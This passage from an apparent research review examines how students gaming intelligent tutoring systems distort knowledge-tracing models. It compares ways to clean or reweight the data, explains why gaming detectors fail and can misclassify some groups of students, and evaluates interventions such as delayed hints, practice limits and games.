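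The researchers based the 5 percent rate on a test of three small language models as graders. They wrote 40 correct answers in standard English and rewrote each with errors typical of second-language writers. One model rejected two of the rewritten answers and none of the originals, a difference of 5 percentage points. The other two models accepted every answer. A difference of two answers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5), and the first model's true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 17 percent. That model also assigned lower confidence on average to the rewritten answers, which is somewhat stronger evidence of bias.

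Kamalov and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown the loop operating with real learners on a working platform. The simulation leaves out teachers, for example, who may notice that a student's exercises are too easy.

### What gaming would have to do to start the same loop

The errors in the drift simulation come from misgraded language. Gaming could act in the same way only under several further assumptions.

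The software could underestimate a student who knows a skill but guesses carelessly, and assign easier exercises as a result. Copied answers have the opposite effect and lead to exercises that are too hard, which the student may then copy as well. Kamalov and colleagues tested a remedy for underestimation. When a student's estimate has stayed well below classmates' for several exercises, their software offers a slightly harder one and raises the estimate if the student passes. This nearly closed the gap in their simulation, but it would make overestimation worse because a student could also pass by copying the answer.

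The underestimate would also have to persist. In the simulation, the grader keeps misjudging the same students' answers. Other students' gaming affects an ordinary student's estimate only through shared parameters, and her own honest answers can correct some of the error. When Kamalov and colleagues started every learner's estimate 0.2 too low, the final gap rose only from 0.037 to 0.044, because later answers soon outweighed the low starting estimate. The effect of a contaminated prior would probably fade in a similar way. Contaminated guess and slip values could cause longer-lasting errors, because the software uses them after every answer.

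The loop would widen a gap between groups only if these errors fell more heavily on one group. Low attainers are the most plausible group, because the differences in gaming by prior attainment are clearer than those by school location, which are small. But a shared parameter applies to every student who practises the skill, so an error in it would harm one group more only if that group started lower, learned more slowly or practised the affected skills more.

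The software would also have to respond to a low estimate by giving exercises that teach less. MATHia instead gives students more practice until they reach the mastery threshold, so an underestimated student loses time but doesn't get stuck with easy material as in the simulation. Systems that follow a preset list of problems don't have this loop.

Errors could grow from one year's students to the next only if developers refit the model on data that its own decisions had shaped. The drift simulation doesn't include this step. Refitting could increase the error if students whose gamed answers count as wrong get more exercises and game those too. It could also reduce the error, because ordinary students who do unnecessary practice add honest answers to the data. The result would depend on which group added more records.

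## Removing gaming data before training

A developer who suspects that gaming has distorted a model can refit it without any data from students who game, or without only the suspect answers. The developer can also give those answers less weight, or keep them and model effort alongside knowledge. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from research on rapid guessing in tests.

### Dropping students or dropping answers

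Suppose 100 students practise a skill. If they all worked honestly, 80 would each solve 80 percent of the problems and the other 20 would each solve 40 percent, for an average of 72 percent. But ten of the weaker students game a fifth of their problems and get all of those wrong. The table shows how the average success rate a developer would calculate depends on which problems these students game.

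| Treatment of the data | They game problems at random | They game only problems they could not solve |
|---|---|---|
| keep everything | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| drop the gamed answers | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| drop the ten students | 75.6% | 75.6% |

Dropping the ten students gives the worst estimate in both cases, because it removes half of the weaker group along with the gaming. *Evaluating the Impact of Careless Responding on Aggregated-Scores*, by Rios, Guo and colleagues, found that dropping whole examinees biased group averages on tests more than dropping single responses did when low effort was related to ability, as it usually is.

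Removing heavy gamers from a tutoring system's training data would also distort the estimated learning rate. In the ASSISTments data that Gong and colleagues studied, the heaviest gamers learned about half as fast as the lightest gamers, even on problems they did not game. Without the heaviest gamers, the estimated rate would be higher, and the software would tend to stop practice too early for slow learners who do not game.

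Dropping only the gamed answers works well when students game at random. But if they game the problems they can't solve, their wrong answers already reflect what they know, and deleting those answers makes these students look more capable than they are. Since students tend to game steps they find hard, real data probably fall between the two columns.

Deleting gamed answers complicates knowledge tracing, which depends on the order of answers. If a developer deletes five gamed exercises from the middle of a sequence, the honest answers before and after them become consecutive. Anything the student learned during those five exercises will then appear to come from a single honest exercise.

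### Giving suspect answers less weight

Many gaming detectors produce a probability instead of a yes or no. A developer can use this probability to weight each answer, so that an answer with a 30 percent chance of being gamed counts as 0.7 of an answer. This avoids treating borderline cases as certain, but only if the probabilities are accurate.

A gaming detector's probabilities often need correcting before they are used to weight students' answers. Only about 5 percent of the real clips in Levin and colleagues' data were gaming, so they added artificial examples until half of the training data was gaming, a common way to help a program learn a rare category. If a detector's probabilities are accurate on the balanced data and it gives a clip a probability of 0.8, the true probability at the real rate is about 0.18. A developer who weights each answer by the probability that it wasn't gamed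 would therefore give this one a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.82.

Robust estimation, a family of statistical methods that limit the influence of unusual data, needs no detector. When estimating an examinee's ability, robust estimators usually give less weight to questions that are far too easy or too hard for that person, because a surprising answer there can move the estimate a long way. The distance between person and question is

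r = a(θ − b)

where θ is ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Two common rules turn this distance into a weight:

- the Huber weight is 1 when r is between −1 and 1, and 1 ÷ |r| otherwise;
- the bisquare weight is (1 − (r/4)²)² when r is between −4 and 4, and 0 otherwise.

Typical cutoffs are 1 for the Huber rule and 4 for the bisquare rule. Suppose a strong student with an ability of 2 clicks carelessly through an easy question, with a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 1, and gets it wrong. The distance is 3, so the wrong answer gets a weight of 0.33 under the Huber rule and 0.19 under the bisquare rule.

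*A Comparison of Robust Likelihood Estimators to Mitigate Bias* tested both rules in a simulation with rapid guessing at rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent. Guessing either depended on how hard the question was or began partway through the test. The robust estimators reduced bias in ability estimates by up to 94 percent compared with the standard method. A reduction that large would shrink an underestimate of half a standard deviation to 0.03 standard deviations. The 94 percent figure applies to the examinees who guessed, and the simulation did not measure whether other people's scores became more accurate.

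Statisticians have developed similar methods for estimating the properties of questions, which are closer to a tutor's shared parameters. Some of these methods give less weight to answer patterns that are improbable under the fitted model. In a tutoring system where most students learn quickly, a long run of wrong answers from an honest slow learner would also be improbable, so such a method could reduce the influence of the students whom the shared model already serves worst.

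### Modelling effort as well as knowledge

The effort-moderated model keeps every record but uses a different formula for answers given without effort. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* gives the version for multiple-choice tests:

P(right) = F × (chance of a right answer with effort) + (1 − F) × 1/h

Here h is the number of options, and F is 1 if the examinee took longer than a set time and 0 otherwise. The chance of a right answer with effort rises with ability, as in an ordinary test model. When F is 0, everyone has the same chance, so the answer provides no information about ability. Researchers often code such answers as missing.

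Welling and colleagues tested how this approach affects comparisons between groups. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people taking a 20-question test, varying the true gap in ability and the amount of guessing, and ran each of 12 conditions 1,000 times. They also tried a person-level correction, which kept everyone's answers and added a marker for people who guessed on at least a tenth of the questions. The table shows errors in the estimated gap when the true gap was one standard deviation and 15 percent of all answers were rapid guesses.

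| Rapid guessing in the weaker and stronger groups | No correction | Person-level marker | Guesses treated as missing, 5-second limit | Guesses treated as missing, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% and 12.5% | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 15% and 15% | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 12.5% and 17.5% | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Without a correction, the gap between the groups looked too small even when both guessed equally often, because guessing lowers a person's expected score more if they would probably have answered correctly. The person-level marker hardly helped. Treating individual guesses as missing removed most of the error, whether the researchers used one time limit for every question or set limits by looking at the spread of response times.

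The correction worked even though the five-second limit missed up to 28 percent of the rapid guesses in some conditions. However, the simulated guesses were easy to separate from honest answers, because a typical guess took 3.5 seconds and honest answers averaged between 15 and 40 seconds. But in a tutoring system, many steps are short enough for an honest student to finish in a few seconds.

In real data, the response times of guesses and honest answers overlap more. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which time limits misclassified 8.0 to 16.4 percent of answers. In the paper's own simulation of 4,680 conditions, the most reliable method fitted two overlapping curves to the response times, one for guesses and one for honest answers.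 Another method was accurate when it worked, but it often set a time limit even when nobody was guessing, which would lead a developer to delete honest answers.

Some fast guesses also contain information. Holopainen and colleagues describe test-takers who glance at a question, realise they can't answer it and guess. Treating that guess as missing discards evidence that the person lacked the knowledge. The effort-moderated model assumes that rapid guessing happens at random, so it becomes less accurate when people guess mainly on questions they can't answer.

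Welling and colleagues also applied the corrections to 478 former university students who took an online reading test in Germany. Only about 3 percent of answers were rapid guesses, so treating them as missing or adding the marker made little difference. The estimated gap between two groups of subjects was 0.66 standard deviations without a correction and as low as 0.59 with one, well within the original 95 percent confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.90.

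#### A version for knowledge tracing

A similar change to BKT would replace F with q, the probability that the student gamed the answer. If g is the chance that a gamed answer is marked right, the two chances of a right answer become

with the skill: (1 − q)(1 − S) + qg

without the skill: (1 − q)G + qg

In this example, the estimated probability that a student knows a skill starts at 0.5, with slip at 0.1, guess at 0.2 and g, the probability that a gamed answer is right, at 0.25. Before the learning step, an honest right answer raises the estimate to 0.82, and an honest wrong answer lowers it to 0.11. If the answer has an even chance of being gamed, the estimate rises to 0.72 when the answer is right and falls to 0.35 when it is wrong. If the student certainly gamed, the estimate stays at 0.5 whether the answer is right or wrong.

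g depends on the type of gaming. It is near 0.25 for random guesses among four options, but near 1 for answers copied from hints in a system that gives credit for them. The model would also need a separate learning rate for gamed exercises, like the one Gong and colleagues fitted. Otherwise, it would count students as learning as much from gaming as from practice.

This approach targets individual answers, whereas BKT's ordinary guess and slip parameters apply to every student who practises a skill. Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, similarly point out that testing models with parameters for guessing and carelessness can affect examinees who do neither. Modelling effort could therefore protect ordinary students better than relying on guess and slip to account for gaming, but it requires a more complicated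 model. Welling and colleagues note that testing models which estimate effort and ability together need large samples, make assumptions about response times, and sometimes fail to produce a stable result.

### How researchers build gaming detectors

All of these repairs except robust estimation need a way to identify gaming. Some detectors use rules written by experts, such as one that flags three hint requests within a few seconds. Others learn from examples that people have labelled.

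Levin and colleagues built detectors of the second type for MATHia. Coders labeled short clips of the log, each covering 20 seconds or eight actions, whichever took longer. Each clip showed what the student typed, the timing, the skill involved, the software's estimate of the student's knowledge and whether each answer was right. The researchers described each clip with 153 numbers, calculated from 17 features such as time per action and recent errors, and trained programs to predict the coders' labels.

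The labels are uncertain. Two coders labelled the same 60 clips and reached a kappa of 0.62, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This meets the usual standard for this kind of work, but at that kappa, two coders who each label 5 percent of clips as gaming would agree on fewer than half of the clips that at least one of them flags.

Because gaming is rare, false alarms are also common among the clips a detector flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips contain gaming. A detector that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest clips will flag 40 gaming clips and about 48 honest ones. If a developer deleted every flagged clip, more than half of the deleted data would be honest work.

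### Why detectors fail in new settings

A detector can also stop working when the software changes. Levin and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on labelled clips from 2005 and tested them on clips from 2021. The table shows each detector's AUC, which measures how well it ranks gaming clips above honest ones.

| Program | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
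|---|---|---|---|
| decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The decision tree, the simplest of the four methods, still performed well. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, dropped to chance. XGBoost, a newer method that also combines trees, did worse than chance. About two times in three, it rated the honest clip as more likely to be gaming than the gaming clip. A developer who used XGBoost to clean new data would have tended to delete honest work and keep the gaming.

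One likely reason is that the 2005 version of XGBoost relied heavily on how the software classified wrong answers. MATHia gives special feedback on errors that match a list of known misconceptions, and that list has changed over the years, so the same wrong answer may look different in the two sets of logs. The 2021 test contained only 31 gaming clips, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops for the three newer methods are too large to be chance.

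Companies can easily refit BKT because ordinary logs contain all the necessary data. Refitting a gaming detector requires new human labels, which are expensive, so companies do it less often. A company could therefore train this year's knowledge model on data cleaned with a detector from many years ago.

Another problem is that some lessons prompt much more gaming than others, so a detector's results may reflect differences between lessons rather than between students. Huang and colleagues addressed this in work published in 2022 and 2023. Their method compares how often the detector flags a student with how often it would be expected to flag anyone on the same steps. A student flagged on 20 percent of steps in a lesson where the average is 25 percent would count as a light gamer, while one flagged on 15 percent in a lesson where the average is 5 percent would count as a heavy one.

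This is a fairer way to judge students, but it doesn't fix the training data. If a confusing lesson leads most students to click through the hints, none of them will stand out, but their records will distort the parameters for that skill. Developers need to know which answers misrepresent what students know, whether the student or the lesson is responsible.

### Looking for anomalies without labels

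Liu and colleagues propose removing suspicious records from student logs before training, without using human labels to find them. They would use unsupervised anomaly detection, which looks for records that differ statistically from the rest and which computer security researchers use to find poisoned data. Liu and colleagues expect this to cost less than labelling and to transfer better between systems, but they warn that it could take more computing and produce more false positives at first. They cite a security study in which anomaly detection improved a poisoned model's accuracy by 15 to 20 percent, but they did not test the idea on student data.

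The idea assumes that gaming is unusual and honest work isn't, but either assumption can be wrong. Under Schultz's broad definition, 35 percent of practice opportunities on the equation problems in her data counted as gaming, so gaming would hardly stand out there. An answer copied from a chatbot may look like any other right answer, and an honest student may look unusual because she reads slowly, uses a screen reader or is learning English.

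Liu and colleagues also mention influence functions, which estimate how much a model would change if one record were missing from its training data. Gamed records can have a large influence, but so can honest records from a small group, because the data contains few others like them. Removing the most influential records could therefore remove much of the model's information about that group.

The simulated data would allow a first test, since the researchers know which records they altered. They could measure how many of those records an anomaly detector finds, how many unaltered ones it flags, and how much accuracy the model regains after cleaning. The results would probably be too optimistic, though, because every simulated random error has a response time of exactly one second. A detector that used response time could find these records far more easily than real gaming.

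### When a detector removes more of one group's data

Suppose a system has 1,000 students. None of them game it, and 100 read slowly. A detector wrongly flags 20 percent of the slow readers and 5 percent of the others as gaming, and the developer drops every flagged student's data from the training set.

| | Slow readers | Other students | Slow readers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| before filtering | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
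| dropped | 20 | 45 | 30.8% |
| after filtering | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |

The drop in slow readers' share from 10 to 8.6 percent would have little effect on a shared model by itself. If slow readers learned at a rate of 0.05 per exercise and the others at 0.15, the weighted average would rise only from 0.140 to 0.141.

Filtering would do more harm to a model meant specifically for slow readers. It would remove a fifth of the model's data, increasing the random error in its estimates by about 12 percent. It could also bias the model, because the detector would probably not choose those 20 students at random. Detectors often use errors and hint requests as signs of gaming, so they are most likely to flag the slow readers who struggle most. Suppose the 20 flagged students learn at 0.02 and the other 80 at 0.0575, for a true group average of 0.05. After filtering, the model would use 0.0575, overestimating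 the group's learning rate by 15 percent. Slow readers would then tend to move on before they had learned the skill.

Counting each remaining slow reader 1.25 times would restore the group's original size but leave the learning rate at 0.0575, because the data from the students who struggled most would still be missing. If the developer also filtered the test data, those students would be missing from the evaluation too, so the model could appear to serve slow readers well.

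Dropping flagged answers instead of flagged students would keep all 100 slow readers in the data. But if the detector mostly flagged their answers to long word problems, the model would lose data on the skills where reading matters most.

Detectors based on other signs could harm other groups. A detector that flags fast answers is unlikely to flag slow readers, but it may flag strong students who answer quickly. Removing their correct answers could make a skill look harder to learn than it is and lead the system to give other students unnecessary practice.

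A developer can look for these problems by comparing false alarms across groups before deleting any data. Levin and colleagues report their detectors' accuracy for all students together, so their results can't show whether false alarms differ between groups. Zambrano and colleagues audited detectors of carelessness as well as BKT, but carelessness means getting a problem wrong despite knowing the skill, so a fair carelessness detector is little evidence that a gaming detector is fair.

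An audit would need many more labels than building a detector usually requires. If slow readers supplied a tenth of the 594 clips from 2021, about 56 of their clips would be honest and three would show gaming. If the measured false-alarm rate for slow readers were 20 percent, the true rate could be from about 10 to 30 percent. Three gaming clips would be far too few to tell whether the detector caught gaming equally well among slow readers and other students.

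## Changing scoring rules and support for students who game

Removing gamed answers from the training data can protect the shared model, but the student who gave those answers may still lack the skill. Schools and developers can also try to reduce gaming itself by changing what earns credit or what help students get when they seem to be gaming.

### When a grading rule makes studying pay

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a student who has a fixed amount of effort and wants the highest possible grade. The teacher wants the student to study but sees only the scores. In the paper's classroom example, the grade combines a test and homework. Studying raises both scores. Cheating on the test raises only the test score, and looking up homework answers raises only the homework score.

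Suppose a student's grade combines a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only one. If the test and homework each count for half the grade, an hour of studying raises the grade by 2 points and an hour of cheating raises it by 1.5. If the test counts for 80 percent, an hour of cheating on it raises the grade by 2.4 points, while studying still raises it by 2. Studying raises the grade at least as much as cheating as long as neither part counts for more than two-thirds.

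Some weighting will make studying the best choice if, and only if,

s(test) / c(test) + s(homework) / c(homework) ≥ 1

Here s is the number of points an hour of studying adds to a score, and c is the number an hour of cheating adds. Each fraction is the time a student would have to cheat to match an hour of studying on that score. In the example, that time is 40 minutes for each score, or 80 minutes in all, so studying is more efficient. If cheating added 5 points an hour, a student would need only 24 minutes for each score, or 48 in all, and no weighting would make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more complicated formula would not help either, as long as higher scores never lower the grade.

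A chatbot makes copying homework much faster, but a supervised test can offset this advantage. Suppose copying adds 10 homework points an hour and supervision makes cheating on the test impossible. Studying is then still the best choice if homework counts for less than a fifth of the grade. So a teacher might be able to keep homework as a small part of the grade.

The same rule can affect two students differently. If a struggling student gains only 1 point on each score from an hour of studying, and cheating still adds 3, the two fractions add up to 0.67, so no weighting will make studying his best choice. Equal weights do work for a classmate who gains 2. A clearer lesson or better help could change this by raising the struggling student's gain from an hour of studying.

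The model assumes that the student knows the rule and responds to it perfectly, and that the teacher knows how effort turns into scores. Few students know how a tutoring system calculates mastery, though many discover that the last hint gives the answer. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of model to people who don't fully understand the rule. Hiding the rule is a poor solution because it favours insiders who know how the system works, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out.

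Students may also want something other than a high grade. Baker, Roll and colleagues found no link between gaming and caring more about performance than learning. A student who clicks through hints out of frustration may not respond to new scoring weights. The model is more useful for homework copying, where the reward is clear, than for gaming in a tutoring system.

### What stricter rules cost honest students

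A developer could make gaming less rewarding by raising the mastery threshold or requiring more right answers in a row. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, examine what such changes cost people who deserve to pass. They define the social burden of a rule as

B = average of the lowest cost of passing, over everyone who deserves to pass

Milli and colleagues model an institution that accepts everyone above a cutoff, where people can spend money or effort to raise their scores. The institution can make fewer mistakes by setting the cutoff higher than it would if nobody manipulated their scores. Milli and colleagues prove that, under broad assumptions about how hard it is to raise a score, any such gain in accuracy increases the burden on deserving people.

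Raising the pass mark adds more practice for students whose scores understate what they can do. Suppose two students both know a skill, but the software's estimate is 90 out of 100 for one and 70 for the other, who misreads word problems. Each extra point takes a minute of practice. With a pass mark of 80, the second student has to practise for ten minutes and the first doesn't have to practise at all. Raising the mark to 90 doubles the second student's practice to 20 minutes, and the first still needs none.

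Milli and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. In calculations that assumed points were equally hard for both groups to gain, a higher cutoff widened the difference in burden. They also showed that the burden can differ between two groups that start with identical scores, if one group finds each point harder to gain.

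Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show how who passes changes when one group can inflate its scores more easily than another. Suppose everyone with a true score of 60 or more deserves to pass. People in group A can inflate their scores by up to 20 points, and people in group B by up to 5. A cutoff of 80 would sort group A perfectly, and 65 would do the same for group B, but the institution has to use one cutoff for both. At 72, it passes people in group A with true scores as low as 52 and fails people in group B with true scores of 60 to 66. Any cutoff between 65 and 80 produces the same two kinds of error.

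Hu and colleagues found that subsidising group B's manipulation can leave both groups worse off when the institution changes its rule in response. This is not an argument against tutoring, because tutoring can raise what a student knows, while their subsidy only makes it easier to inflate a score.

Hu and colleagues' model fits gaming that depends on money or family, such as using a paid chatbot or having a parent do the homework. It fits hint abuse less well, since clicking through hints takes every student about the same effort. It also assumes that the disadvantaged group manipulates less, whereas low-attaining students tend to game tutoring systems more.

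The term "social burden" describes extra exercises well when the student already knows the skill. The exercises may be worth doing for a student who is still learning, as they were for some slow learners in Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation.

### Giving back the work a student skipped

In *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006), Baker, Corbett and colleagues tested software that gave students extra exercises on material they had gamed. The software also showed an animated dog that looked pleased when students made an effort and frustrated when they gamed. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) reports that students with the dog gamed less and did better on a post-test than a control group without it.

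Supplementary exercises make gaming less attractive because it no longer saves much time, and they give students another chance to learn the skill. But students got the dog and the exercises together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Li, Zou and colleagues note in *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System* that developers did not adopt the approach at scale. They suggest that it may have been too intrusive, or that writing extra exercises for a whole year's course may have been too much work.

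Other researchers have shown students charts of their own behaviour. Two studies found that this reduced gaming, but neither measured whether students learned more. Vanacore and colleagues also warn that students could learn to game the charts.

### Delaying help or adding a game

Vanacore and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of 1,976 seventh-grade students in one school district in the southeastern United States. Students worked on algebra in nine weekly half-hour sessions, then took a test of ten multiple-choice questions. The trial compared four programs:

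- ASSISTments with hints and marking available during each problem (402 students);
- ASSISTments with the same problems, but with hints and marking only after each problem set (385 students);
- DragonBox, a game in which students free a dragon from a box by isolating it, which is equivalent to solving for x (372 students);
- From Here to There!, a game in which students transform one expression into another by moving its parts around (817 students).

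The researchers measured gaming only in the first group, where a rule-based detector flagged 4.6 percent of 20-second clips. They used pre-test results, demographic data and other background information to estimate how much each student in the other groups would have gamed with immediate help. The table gives each alternative's estimated effect on test scores compared with immediate help, in standard deviations. A student with a "high" tendency has about 2.7 times the average student's odds of gaming in any clip.

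| Alternative to immediate help | Average tendency to game | High tendency to game |
|---|---|---|
| help after each problem set | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| From Here to There! | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| DragonBox | +0.08 | +0.12 |

Delayed help lowered the average student's score and made no difference to a student with a high tendency to game. The estimate favours delay only for the roughly 5 percent of the sample who game even more than that. Delaying everyone's help would therefore harm many students for the possible benefit of a few. Even that benefit is uncertain, because there is about a 10 percent chance that students who game respond no better to delay than other students do.

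The researchers had predicted that both games would help students who tend to game the system. From Here to There! appears to have done the opposite, perhaps because its goals are abstract and students have to work out the scoring themselves. DragonBox seems to have helped students whatever their tendency to game the system, and the difference between its two estimates could easily be due to chance. Richey and colleagues had found that a game about decimals reduced gaming the system and improved learning, so a game's design probably matters more than whether students are given a game at all.

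None of the alternatives came close to removing the disadvantage of students who game. Students with a high tendency to game scored about half a standard deviation lower than average students, after adjusting for pre-test scores. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and lost many participants, though an earlier analysis found that this did not bias the comparison between programs.

A shorter delay may do less harm. Murray and VanLehn (2005) advised students to ask for hints only when they needed them and delayed each hint by ten seconds. Students used fewer hints, and their overall performance did not change. Students with little prior knowledge may have done better, but the study was too small to confirm this. Li and colleagues add that some students found another way to game.

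### Limiting practice for everyone

After-school centres in China use the learning platform Kupei with students in grades 4 to 9. Students had found two ways to game it. Some entered random answers until the system repeated questions whose answers they had already seen. Others opened a set of questions, quit to find the answers, and came back within ten minutes to enter them.

Li and colleagues describe three changes to the platform. It limited how many practice sets students could do on one concept in a day and made them wait 36 hours before trying again. It warned students before their last chance of the day. It also required students who answered too quickly and did poorly to review a video or notes.

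The researchers compared the 15 days before the changes with the 15 days after, for 343 mathematics students and 345 English students. Gaming fell by about half in mathematics and a quarter in English. Most of the fall in mathematics came from students who had been quitting to look up answers. The number who ran through the questions until the questions repeated did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

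Students also worked more slowly after the changes. In the second practice set, the average time per mathematics question rose from 80 to 117 seconds, and accuracy rose from 59 to 67 percent. Accuracy rose more among students who had gamed before.

The study had no control group, so these gains are hard to attribute to the changes. Accuracy in the first mathematics set also rose, from 60 to 66 percent, even though students spent less time on each question and had not yet seen the warning. Easier topics or another two weeks of teaching could explain this. The researchers also chose the "gamers" by their behaviour in the first period, so some would probably have gamed less in the second without any intervention. The study had no separate test of learning. Three of its four authors worked for the education company Learnta.

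The limits applied to everyone, including the 250 mathematics students whom the researchers had not found gaming in the first period. A student who was close to understanding a concept might have had to wait 36 hours for another try. Li and colleagues suggest a break could help students who are stuck, but did not test this separately. They acknowledge that students may let the required video play without watching it, or come to resent the material.

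### Giving priority to students who don't game

Liu and colleagues propose that a system pause its recommendations for students it suspects of gaming and give priority to students who behave normally. They presented the idea at the 2026 Learning Analytics and Knowledge conference but did not test it.

There is a reasonable case for protecting ordinary students in this way. Recommendations based on copied answers are likely to be wrong, so a student who copied may lose little when they stop. If a human tutor has only an hour, helping a student who is clicking through hints to finish early leaves less time for a classmate who has tried and failed. Some students may also game the system more if doing so brings them extra attention.

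Pausing recommendations for a student who games the system does not remove his answers from the training data. A developer can protect his classmates from contaminated data by giving those answers less weight when refitting the model, without withholding any exercises or help from him. The argument for giving other students priority applies only to scarce help, such as a teacher's time, and recommended exercises usually aren't scarce.

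The main objection is that the proposal could take help away from the students who need it most. In the trial that Vanacore and colleagues analysed, students with lower scores on the state mathematics test were more likely to game. A student who games because she is stuck would lose the system's guidance, and if the software also paused her practice, she would have less chance of catching up.

The system may also misclassify a student as gaming. Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, applied simple rules to ASSISTments sessions and had two people independently label 100 of them. Among the sessions on which the two people agreed, the rules had flagged 21 as gaming. The people labelled only nine of those 21 as gaming, seven as wheel spinning, four as mixed and one as off task.

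If those proportions held in a classroom, pausing recommendations for every flagged session would take them away from seven stuck students for every nine who were gaming. The sample is small, and the true share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 22 to 66 percent. The rules were also crude, since asking for the final hint on a first attempt was enough to trigger a flag. Even a better detector would probably confuse some stuck students with students who were gaming.

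Liu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say that responses to gaming should be supportive and not purely punitive, and suggest that teachers use the detector's results to help students develop better habits. The pause would conflict with that suggestion if the same students lost their recommendations while they waited for a teacher.

### When the system is wrong about a student

A detector can wrongly flag a student who is stuck, or miss a student who is gaming. The harm from each mistake depends on how the system responds to a flag.

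| Response to a flag | A stuck student whom the system flags | A gaming student whom the system misses |
|---|---|---|
| delay hints | waits for help she needs | keeps copying |
| remove credit or pause recommendations | loses credit or guidance | keeps undeserved credit |
| assign extra exercises | gets more problems she can't solve | moves on without the skill |
| offer an explanation or a teacher's visit | gets help she needs | gets no extra help |

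Penalties are the riskiest response to an uncertain gaming flag. A stuck student who is wrongly penalized loses something she has earned or needs, and she may have no way to prove she was trying. Penalties are easier to defend when a teacher has checked what happened and the student can appeal.

Hint delays burden students less if they last only a few seconds. Delaying hints for everyone avoids the need to judge individual students but makes honest students wait too, including those who are right to ask for help immediately. Vanacore and colleagues suggest delaying help only when a student seems to be gaming, but warn that this could frustrate students and make them disengage. In their trial, every student in the delayed group waited, so the results don't show whether a targeted delay would work.

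Extra exercises suit a student who skipped work he could have done, but a student who has already failed ten problems probably needs an explanation instead. A system that cannot distinguish the two could first ask the student to solve one problem without hints. If he solves it, he can move on; otherwise, the system can explain the step and then give him a similar problem. A student flagged by mistake would lose a minute or two. This check is only a suggestion, and none of these trials tested it.

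When flagged students get help instead of a penalty, a mistaken flag mostly burdens whoever provides the help. A teacher who helps a student who doesn't need it has less time for the rest of the class. Software could provide some of this support more cheaply, but it may not adapt well to gaming. Meng and Lin tested five AI tutors, all older models, on simulated students who were working, gaming, stuck or off task. An automatic judge gave the tutors almost the same scores in every case, with average differences of 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are little evidence of learning, and the judge's ratings did not fully match human ratings.

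Developers can improve a lesson without judging individual students. If clearer instructions or more useful hints make honest work easier, a stuck student benefits whether or not anyone thinks she is gaming. The developer does most of the work, and can begin with the lessons that students game most. A redesign can still fail, as From Here to There! apparently did for students who tend to game. Developers can reduce that risk by first trying a new version on randomly chosen students and checking its effect separately for those who tend to game and for everyone else.
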